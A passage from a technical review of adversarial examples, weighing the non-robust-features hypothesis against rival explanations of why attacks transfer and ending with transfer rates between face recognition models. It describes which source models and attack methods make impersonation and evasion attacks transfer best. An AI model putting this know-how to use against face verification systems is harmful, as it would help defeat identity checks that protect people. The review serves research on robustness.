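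The fixed-label set is the harder test because the visible content of its pictures is misleading. In the random-label set, the visible dog is unrelated to the label, so learning what dogs look like doesn't help a network. In the fixed-label set, every picture of a dog has the label "frog". A network that learned only this rule would fit its training data perfectly, but it would label every normal dog a frog and have an accuracy of about 0%. To do better, the network has to give more weight to the patterns it learned from the perturbations than to the visible dog in many pictures.

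The toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker shifts the 10,000 weak numbers by 0.06 against the label and then switches the label. The weak numbers now agree with the new label as they did with the old one, while the first number disagrees with it 95% of the time. The best classifier for this relabelled data counts the first number as evidence for the opposite label, but the weak numbers together outweigh it. On normal data, this classifier is still right 99.4% of the time.

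Results from real networks are much less clear-cut. When Ilyas and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network trained on the fixed-label set on normal pictures, it chose the true class for 43.7% of them. For 16.2% it chose the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of the training pictures. They then built another fixed-label set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. A network trained on this set chose the true class for only 5.8% of the test pictures and the next class for 65.5%. Whether a small perturbation towards t teaches a new network about t therefore depends on which network the attacker computes it on, as one would expect if ordinary networks rely on fragile features and robust ones mostly do not.

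The team also checked whether the results were specific to the CIFAR-10 test set, which researchers have reused for years. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar pictures, networks trained on the fixed-label set scored 44% and those trained on the random-label set scored 55%.

### Goh's leakage objection

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that new networks might be learning faint traces of robust features. For example, if a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the budget lets an attacker move it by only 0.1, the feature is robust. With random labels, it averages 0 for both the pictures labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog". The attack then pushes it towards the target, so the averages become 0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A network can learn from this small difference that positive values mean "cat", and that rule works perfectly on normal pictures, where the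 values are 1 and −1.

To measure the effect, Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, each of which is a weighted sum of pixels. The robustness of such features can be calculated exactly, so Goh did not have to infer it from the failure of a particular attack. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 sets using only these ten features. Its accuracy on normal test pictures was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set.

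Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage matters more than Goh's comparison suggests. The leaked features recover 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above the 10% that guessing would give, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, since a deep network could probably extract more from robust features than a linear classifier does.

The fixed-label set avoids the problem. If cats are labelled "dog" and dogs are labelled "cat", the attack changes the feature from 1 to 0.9 for cats and from −1 to −0.9 for dogs. Positive values still go with the label "dog", so the leak only makes a misleading feature slightly less misleading. Goh's 6.81% is below chance, which fits this explanation. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on the fixed-label set, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that avoiding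 leakage was one of their main reasons for building it. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

### How well the result replicates

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-label experiment with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and larger perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both relabelled experiments with a ResNet-50 and found 62.0% for the random-label set, almost the same as the original, and 33.4% for the fixed-label set, which is about ten points lower. The fixed-label results on CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

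| Experiment | True class | Next class in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, 8 steps per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | 33.4% | not given |

All four networks did much better than chance on the true classes, which supports the basic finding. The influence of the perturbation relative to the visible content was less consistent. Under the per-pixel budget, which most face papers use, Nakkiran's network chose the class suggested by the visible content more often than the true one.

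*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also rebuilt the robust set. A model trained on it in the ordinary way reached 84.5% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% against changes of up to 3 steps per pixel value, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the original pictures, but fell to 2.0% at 8 steps.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tried to make pictures useless as training data. They changed each pixel value in the CIFAR-10 training pictures by up to 8 steps and kept the correct labels. A ResNet-18 learned the perturbed pictures almost perfectly but scored 6.25% on normal ones, compared with 90.5% after training with random noise of the same size. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the wrong classes that the attacked network gave the perturbed pictures, new networks of five designs reached 74% to 79%.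 These figures may be so much higher than the original ones because the perturbation budget was larger, since 8 steps per value permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74.

In another experiment by Fowl and colleagues, the attack moved each class three places along the list, so that cats became "frogs" and frogs became "trucks". They removed every picture of a cat from the training set. The new network could still recognise normal cats, which it had never seen, because other pictures with perturbations towards "cat" remained. But it tended to misclassify normal frogs as trucks. The cat pictures had been the only ones labelled "frog", and without them the network had learned to associate the appearance of frogs with the label "truck". So the new networks also use visible features, especially when the perturbations contain no competing features.

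Two theoretical papers help explain these results. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained on samples at right angles to each other, and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough class features for a network to generalise. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a similar result for any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough. The networks in the experiments are far deeper, so the proofs only partly explain the findings.

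### Is the new network copying the old one?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the training data), had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on only these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on only the clothing pictures and these digit labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

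Wallace argued that the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues work in the same way. A trained network's mistakes carry information about that network, so a new network trained on them partly copies it, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but argued that this supports their account. They reasoned that if the attack had changed only features that are useless on normal pictures, the new network would have copied those features and done poorly on normal test pictures. They also pointed to Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer. These fool the original network, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

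Fowl and colleagues ran a control that helps to judge how much copying alone can achieve. They labelled photographs of house numbers with the outputs of their CIFAR-10 network and trained new networks on the result. These reached 30% to 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about half of what the perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures gave but well above chance. This supports Wallace's argument that a network's outputs on irrelevant pictures reveal quite a lot about it. In the fixed-label set, unlike in Wallace's sets, the labels follow from the original classes by a rule, without consulting the network, so information about the network can enter only through the perturbations.

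### The transfer test on five architectures

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, the source model's adversarial examples should work best on architectures that readily learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label set they had built with a ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on normal test images. They also trained the same architectures on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. Architectures that learned more from the fixed-label set were also fooled more often. The pattern was the same when they counted only cases in which the second model predicted the class the attacker had chosen, which more closely resembles impersonation.

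Five architectures can't establish much on their own. A perfect match between the two rankings would be fairly unlikely by chance, since unrelated rankings of five items agree completely once in 120 times, but the strength of the relationship would remain very uncertain. With a correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.99.

More architectures would narrow that interval but would not settle the cause. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might both learn more from the ResNet-50's perturbations and be more easily fooled by them, for reasons largely unrelated to predictive features in the data. The two measurements are also closely related, since both depend on how strongly an architecture responds to those perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues later added a point for Nakkiran's perturbations, which fell on the same trend line. This point is a useful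 check at the low end, but it represents a different way of making perturbations, not a sixth architecture. The test result agrees with a prediction that could have failed, so it is some evidence that shared features contribute to transfer, but it doesn't show that they cause most of it.

### Limits of the design

The relabelled sets show that useful non-robust features exist and that networks can learn them even when the visible content suggests a different label. They do not show how much a network relies on these features after training on normal data, where robust and non-robust features indicate the same label, or that every adversarial example uses them. Test accuracy reflects what a new network learned from tens of thousands of perturbations together, and many of those perturbations could exploit flaws of the original ResNet-50 and contain nothing useful for the new network to learn.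 The perturbations also came from standard gradient attacks, and adversarial examples found in other ways may rely less on useful features.

The main experiments all use the same object classes in training and testing, whereas face verification involves new people. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the training photographs of 50 people in a face collection, but they kept the correct labels and tested recognition of those same people. A fixed-label test for face verification would have to move one person's photographs towards another's, relabel them, and measure accuracy on pairs of people whom the new network has never seen.

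## Evidence for other causes of adversarial examples and of transfer

The relabelled training sets show that many perturbations contain features a new network can use, but not how many adversarial examples work without such features or whether transfer has causes other than shared features.

### Perturbations that fool one network but not its copies

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit the errors of a single network. An ordinary targeted attack on a network f looks for a picture x′ with a low loss for the attacker's target class. Nakkiran trained ten copies of f, with the same ResNet-18 design and the same CIFAR-10 training pictures but different random starting weights, and minimized the sum

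L(f, x′, target class) + average over the copies of L(copy, x′, true class)

This sum is small only if f calls a dog a plane while the copies still call it a dog. Nakkiran then tried the pictures on a freshly trained copy that had played no part in the attack. The table gives the share of pictures that each network assigned to the target class:

| Attack and budget | Attacked network f | Fresh copy |
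|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 steps per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, 8 steps per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

So the model f makes errors that another network with the same design and training data does not share. An attacker who looks for these model-specific errors finds one for almost every picture.

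Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-label experiment with these perturbations. At 8 steps per value, the new network chose the true class for 2.5% of normal test pictures and the next class in the list for 75.9%. It had learned from the misleading visible content and apparently learned nothing useful from the perturbations. But this result is harder to interpret because the second term of the sum rewards changes that make a dog look even more like a dog to the copies. In a picture labelled "frog", such changes strengthen the misleading rule.

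Random labels avoid the problem because they have no connection with the true class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, also tested random labels. A network trained on the non-transferring perturbations with random labels scored 11.3% on normal pictures, where guessing scores 10%. A network trained on ordinary perturbations with random labels scored 62.0%.

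In their reply to Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas's team pointed out that these perturbations do not transfer and that models trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. They took this as further support for a link between transfer and useful features. The support is weaker than it looks, because Nakkiran's sum penalizes anything that would lead the copies away from the true class, so it tends to remove both transferability and usefulness for training, whatever causes them.

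Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran made a set of all-black and all-white pictures with a little pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of the pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so its later vulnerability came from memorizing the wrong labels.

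### How common are model-specific flaws?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit flaws without specifically targeting them. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and averaged their outputs, which are probabilities for each class. They measured how much this average changes when the perturbation is added, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities. They then divided the result by the typical distance between normal pictures of the two classes involved. If an attack makes the network classify a dog as a frog, a score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the average output as much as replacing a normal dog picture with a normal frog picture typically does. A score near 0 means that the average hardly changes, and Crawford and colleagues count such a case as a flaw.

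Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of perturbation survive augmentation. During training, developers usually flip, crop and slightly rotate pictures at random and vary their colours, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes. After the same changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples with ε = 16 kept the attacker's target label. Only 3.9% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it, and 85.7% went back to the true label. The flaws that Nakkiran's examples exploit evidently depend on a precise arrangement of pixels.

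This matters for faces because preprocessing also shifts pixels. A perturbation that relies on a flaw may therefore work on a finished 112 × 112 crop but fail after a complete system processes the photograph again. This is an inference from a test on object pictures, and face preprocessing differs from the augmentation in that test.

The share of flaws falls steeply as the budget grows. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1:

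| Budget ε | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

At ε = 1, the attack succeeded on only about a third of the pictures, and most of those successes exploited flaws. Exploiting a flaw seems to take a smaller change to the picture than reversing a feature that the copies share. At the ε values of 8 to 10 common in face research, attacks on the ordinary network rarely exploited flaws.

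But a score of 0.1 means only that the copies' average output moved by a tenth of the distance between two normal pictures, which may be far too little to change their answer. In Nakkiran's experiment, about half of the ordinary adversarial examples at ε = 8 failed to make a fresh copy choose the target class. Most perturbations of this size probably affect something that retrained copies have in common, but often too weakly for the attacker's purpose.

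The score also can't show that the common element is a useful feature. It measures transfer between copies that share an architecture and a training procedure as well as the data, so a weakness that comes with the architecture would raise the score too.

Results from sharpness-aware minimization are better evidence that two separate weaknesses exist. This training method looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At ε = 3, it reduced the share of scores below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest perturbation that affected the shared features was about 3 steps per pixel value on average, the same as after ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to about 13.

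### Why "robust" pictures do not make a robust network

Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features gives a new network some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, robust accuracy at ε = 8 was 61.6% after adversarial training and 2.0% after ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures.

Li and colleagues also found little robustness in networks trained on rebuilt pictures, and concluded that fragile features in the data can't be the only source of vulnerability. They showed that the training procedure matters too. With the same pictures, robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rose from 8.2% without augmentation to 20.8% with random flips, crops and colour changes.

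If the rebuilt pictures contained only robust features, the remaining vulnerability would have to come from something else, such as model-specific flaws. Crawford and colleagues tested this with their score and found that only 9.6% of the successful adversarial examples at ε = 8 scored below 0.1. They then rebuilt the pictures a second time, using the features of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The results resembled the random pictures the procedure started from, as they do when the features come from an ordinary network. The new network had apparently learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed to contain only robust ones.

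A possible reason is that fragile features are often small parts of robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* gives the example of a cat's whiskers, a detail that predicts the class well but that a small change can disturb. The paper calls such features entangled, and contrasts them with dataset artefacts that have nothing to do with the animal.

To look for entangled features, they trained networks on fixed-label sets, in which only the perturbations point to the right class, and tested them on pictures rebuilt from robust networks. Accuracy was 22% to 24% on nine ImageNet classes (chance is 11%) and 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10%). A network that had learned only the misleading visible content would score below chance, so even these low scores suggest that the networks learned something useful from the perturbations. However, if rebuilt pictures also contain non-robust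 features, as the results of Crawford and colleagues suggest, the networks could have recognised those directly. Under either reading, the procedure does not divide the contents of a picture into robust and non-robust parts.

### Training methods that do not use labels

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They took these features from ordinary classifiers and used them to train networks with three methods that don't need labels: contrastive learning, masked-image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

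On Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels on non-robust features reached 65% of the accuracy of training on full pictures. For the diffusion model, the figure was only 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. The pattern also held in the other direction on CIFAR-10, where non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy when the new network also learned contrastively, but 18.7% when it learned from labels. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

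Adversarial examples showed the same division. Examples made on a ResNet-50 trained with labels transferred well to two other architectures trained with labels, but poorly to a ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning. The training method therefore affected transfer more than the architecture did.

All of these measurements are compatible with the shared-feature account. If attacks transfer between models because the models rely on the same fragile features, they should transfer poorly between models that learn different ones. Ilyas and colleagues define a "useful" feature as one that is correlated with the label, so a feature can be useful even if some training methods don't pick it up.

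The comparison was also uneven, because Li and colleagues limited the perturbations in the non-robust pictures to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 but put no limit on the changes in the robust ones. Preserving a faint pattern associated with the label "ship" does little to help a network fill in hidden patches of a cat, however well the pattern predicts that label, and the network isn't given labels during this training. The low scores may therefore mean that these methods fail to learn the patterns, rather than that the patterns lack information.

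The failure to transfer also came partly from how Li and colleagues computed the attack. Adversarial examples computed on the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the embedding of the altered picture away from that of the original, reduced it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss itself reduced it to 0.8%. The simpler attack closely resembles dodging in face verification.

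The face models described so far all learn from identity labels, so the objection is weaker for them than for object recognition as a whole. It would apply to a face model first trained without labels.

### Linear models, aligned gradients and smooth sources

Other explanations of transfer start from the shape of the functions that models compute. Suppose an attacker takes a step of length ε along the source model's gradient, gₛ. If gₜ is the target model's gradient for the same picture, then for small steps

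rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖gₜ‖ × cos(gₛ, gₜ)

where ‖gₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient. If the cosine is 0.25, the attacker needs a perturbation four times as large as someone with access to the target. A cosine of zero means that the step does nothing, however vulnerable the target is.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linear approximation holds well beyond tiny steps, and that the cosine between the two models' gradients is high because the models have similar weights. Their best evidence is that different models made the same mistakes on altered digits. Shared features could also explain this, since models that rely on the same features can have similar weights. If the weights were similar for a reason unrelated to the data, such as a common architecture, the linear explanation would still predict transfer, but the shared-features explanation would not.

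Linearity also predicts that a single large step should transfer about as well as many small ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16 and tested on other ImageNet models. The one-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 itself only 49.2% of the time, against 99.6% for ten small steps. But it fooled all seven other ordinarily trained models more often than the ten-step attack did. For example, it fooled VGG-16 (a convolutional network) 54.6% of the time, against 36.5% for the ten-step attack. The extra steps mostly exploited details specific to the ResNet-50.

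This partly supports the linear account, although a single step also changes every pixel value by the full budget, whereas small steps can partly cancel out. Linearity doesn't explain why other ten-step attacks transfer much better than the single step.

The smoothness of the source model's loss may explain that. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) names three quantities that affect transfer. Two of them, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's, appear in the formula above. The third is how much the source model's loss varies at the attack point. If the loss is very uneven there, the gradient reflects local bumps that another model is unlikely to share, so a smoother source should give perturbations that transfer better.

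The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues contains suggestive evidence. Several attacks smooth the calculation without changing the source network. One corrects each gradient with an average over nearby pictures, and another looks for altered pictures whose neighbours also fool the source. Success rates on VGG-16 and on Swin, a vision transformer, were as follows:

| Attack computed on a ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin |
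|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | 36.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and gradients from nearby pictures | 70.8% | 53.5% |
| Aimed at a flat region | 87.8% | 53.7% |

The ResNet-50 had learned the same features in every row, so the overlap between its features and the target's can't explain the differences, and the attack's path must matter too. Those who attribute transfer to shared features can reply that averaging cancels the parts of the gradient specific to the source model and keeps the parts that reverse features common to both models. On that view, averaging helps an attacker find features that the models already share.

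### Overlapping regions of error

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes transfer geometrically. For a given picture, each model has many directions in which a small step causes an error. These directions span the model's adversarial subspace, and a perturbation transfers if it lies in the subspaces of both models.

Such an overlap is unlikely to arise by chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two randomly oriented 100-dimensional subspaces almost certainly share no direction in a space that large. Something must shape both models in a similar way. The geometric account doesn't explain what it is, but the features in the data are one candidate.

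Waseda and colleagues used a measure from this work to compare models. They moved away from a picture in the source model's attack direction, measured the distance at which each model changed its answer, and took the difference between the two distances. The smaller the difference, the more often both models made the same mistake, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 in every setting they plotted. This is good evidence that transferable attacks cross nearby boundaries. But distance along the attack direction is almost a measure of transfer already, so the high correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

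A perturbation that fools many models but from which a new network can learn nothing is possible under the geometric account but not under the shared-feature account. Nakkiran's perturbations don't fool many models, and a new network can learn nothing from them, so they can't show which account is right.

### Interference between features

A newer explanation is that adversarial examples exploit interference between features that share a network's limited internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Few features are active in any normal picture, so the interference usually does little harm, but an attacker can activate many features at once.

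For example, suppose a network has to find which of four classes, A to D, has the most evidence, but can pass on only two numbers. It might represent A and C as opposite directions on one axis and B and D as opposite directions on the other. Its score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. If an input has evidence of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and none for C or D, the network correctly classifies it as A. If an attacker raises the evidence for C to 0.15, the score for A falls to 0.85 and the network classifies the input as B, although the evidence for A and B has not changed and A is still the correct answer.

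Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (an earlier version was called *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*), studied networks of this kind. They derived the best attack from the arrangement of the directions. To turn class j into class k, the attacker changes each input in proportion to

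w · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where w is the direction of the class to which the input belongs. Standard gradient attacks found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 between the two. When the researchers gave the network as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

In that control, the task stayed the same but the vulnerability disappeared, because the network no longer had to compress its features. An explanation based only on the data would not predict this. Interference also explains transfer, since an attack depends only on the angles between feature directions. If one model's arrangement of these directions is a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbation is optimal for both. This is why transfer in the toy models rose steeply as the arrangements became more alike.

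The evidence from real images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier. If interference shapes attacks, a perturbation that changes the prediction from truck to car should also affect the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship, in a pattern that the classifier's weights predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network's accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes similarly, which could produce transfer, but the reported transfer rates come from the toy models.

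Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 numbers and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

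Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into separate features. It reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition, meaning they packed their features less tightly. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. As Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so how much it contributes to adversarial examples is unknown. They did not test transfer.

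The effect of weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, could help distinguish interference from smoothness as a cause. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, stronger weight decay makes a model's input gradients smaller and the model more robust. Stevinson and colleagues found that it also reduced the effective dimensions of a vision transformer's activations from about 29 to 6, and that the correlation between the attacks and the interference pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that weight decay may therefore create vulnerability. However, their correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

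Interference and shared features are harder to tell apart with relabelled pictures, because the attack in the formula above also raises the evidence for the target class itself. A new network could therefore learn something true from the perturbations even if interference caused most of the attack's effect. Interference is somewhat plausible for faces at first sight, because a model trained on MS1MV2 has to place the centres of 85,000 people in 512 dimensions, and they can't all be at right angles. But the resulting overlaps may or may not help an attacker against people outside the training set, since the system discards the centres and compares embeddings.

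### Slightly robust source models

If ordinary models rely on largely the same fragile features, an ordinary source model should be a good choice for an attacker. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found a better one. They computed targeted adversarial examples with ε = 16 for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the ℓ2 budget of their adversarial training. The table gives the share that ordinary target models assigned to the attacker's class:

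| Target model | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A budget of 0.1 is tiny for an ImageNet picture, yet it nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. The last row is also relevant to Li and colleagues' argument, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with written descriptions. Changing the source model allowed attacks to transfer despite a difference in training method that had stopped almost all of them.

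To test whether the networks' features overlap, Springer and colleagues altered pictures until the source network's last-layer activations resembled those for an unrelated target picture. They then measured how similar the two pictures' activations were in other networks. With an ordinary source, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 in VGG-16 and 0.07 in ViT. It rose to 0.53 and 0.20 with a source trained at 0.1, and fell back to 0.33 and 0.09 with a source trained at 5. The typical cosine for unrelated pictures may differ between networks, so the changes within one network are more informative than the levels.

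Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may not share many features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. This conflicts with the premise that separately trained models rely on largely the same non-robust features. It suggests a weaker premise, that each ordinary network has many fragile features of its own and shares a smaller set with others. A little adversarial training removes the most fragile features from the source model, so the attack has to use the rest, which other networks seem more likely to share.

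Smoothness is a competing explanation, since adversarial training also makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. But if smoothness were the cause, more adversarial training should keep improving transfer from the source, at least until the attack has trouble fooling the source itself. Instead, transfer to ordinary convolutional models peaked at a budget of about 0.1 and fell well before the largest budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use, so attacks on these networks don't change those features. This fits the results for adversarially trained targets, where transfer kept increasing substantially as the source became more robust.

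### When transfer fails or leads to another mistake

Adversarial examples often transfer less well between models with different architectures. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, the plain ten-step attack on a ResNet-50 fooled three other convolutional networks 18% to 37% of the time and four vision transformers only 8% to 16%. GRA, one of the stronger attacks, fooled the convolutional networks 82% to 85% of the time and the transformers 46% to 73%. A low transfer rate can thus reflect a weak attack as much as a real difference between models. All the explanations above predict worse transfer between less similar models, so the gap is not evidence for one over another. The gap matters for newer face models built on vision transformers, because an attacker may try to fool them with adversarial examples made on an older convolutional model.

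Waseda and colleagues found that an attack can also fool the target model but cause a different mistake from the one it causes on the source model. On STL-10, another set of object photographs, about 20% of one-step targeted examples led to different mistakes even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. With larger perturbations, the two networks made the same mistake more often, but different mistakes did not become less common.

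Simple linearity does not explain well why two models can mistake the same adversarial example for different classes, because nearly linear models with similar weights should make the same mistakes. Waseda and colleagues proposed that models use the same non-robust features differently. To test this, they altered pictures so that one network took them for one class and a second network for another, which worked on over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They then trained new networks on these pictures, using either the first network's answers or the second's as labels.

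When the attacked pair was two ResNet-18 networks with the same starting weights, training on either set of labels gave 50% to 59% accuracy on normal pictures. The same perturbations therefore contained useful features of both classes. The results were less consistent when the attacked pair was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. With the labels from the attacked VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 stayed at 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. Either the ResNet-18's training failed or it could not use features that a VGG-16 learned easily.

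An attacker who wants a particular mistake can compute the perturbation on several models at once, so that it has to rely on features they all use. Waseda and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures using a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG-16 that was not used in the attack. When they added a third network, a DenseNet-121, to the attack, the number of pictures on which the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16 made the same mistake rose from 426 to 842, while the number on which they made different mistakes fell only from 250 to 216. The attack fooled the ResNet-18 itself on 60% of the pictures instead of 92%, because it gave up perturbations that worked only on that model.

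## Transfer rates between face recognition models

The experiments on pictures of objects suggest that separately trained networks share some non-robust features, but they don't show how often a photograph altered to fool one face recognition model also fools another. Zhong and Deng measured this for impersonation, varying the models' training data, loss function and architecture one at a time.

The test used 10,000 pairs of different people. In each pair, the photograph to be altered came from the web collection MS-Celeb-1M and the target photograph from another, VGGFace2. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10 steps, and the false accept rate was one in a thousand. The first rates below are from 2020 and come from the plain iterative attack. Attacks have since become much stronger, but a weak attack shows the differences between models more clearly.

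### Changing the training data

For the first comparison, Zhong and Deng trained four ResNet-50 networks with the softmax loss, each on a different collection of faces. The rows show the source model's training data and the columns the target model's:

| Source | VGGFace2 | MS-Celeb-1M | IMDb-Face | WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | – | 32.24% | 53.90% | 65.95% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 25.19% | – | 37.57% | 36.43% |
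| IMDb-Face | 15.67% | 12.71% | – | 30.90% |
| WebFace | 7.29% | 4.95% | 11.10% | – |

Attacks from the VGGFace2 model on the WebFace model succeeded nine times as often as attacks in the other direction. The cosine between two models' gradients for a given picture is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself.

The toy model with 10,000 weak numbers suggests one explanation. Suppose a broad model averages all 10,000 and a narrow one averages only 5,000. An attack computed on the broad model shifts everything the narrow model uses and reduces its accuracy to 1.7%. An attack computed on the narrow model shifts only half of what the broad model uses and leaves its accuracy at 50%. A network trained on WebFace may well learn fewer of the useful features than one trained on VGGFace2, because WebFace has 0.49 million photographs (about 46 per person) and VGGFace2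 has 3.31 million (about 360 per person).

Dataset size can't fully explain the difference, since MS-Celeb-1M is larger than VGGFace2, yet adversarial examples made with the model trained on it transferred less well. All the target photographs came from VGGFace2, which may also have helped the VGGFace2 model, since it may have seen the same people in training.

### Changing the loss or the architecture

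Zhong and Deng then kept the ResNet-50 and the WebFace data and varied the loss:

| Source | Softmax | Triplet | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 9.92% | 20.69% | 24.36% |
| Triplet | 27.17% | – | 57.82% | 61.32% |
| CosFace | 11.78% | 14.13% | – | 31.56% |
| ArcFace | 6.43% | 7.93% | 16.89% | – |

The triplet model is the best source for every target and, on average, the hardest target. ArcFace is the worst source and, on average, the easiest target.

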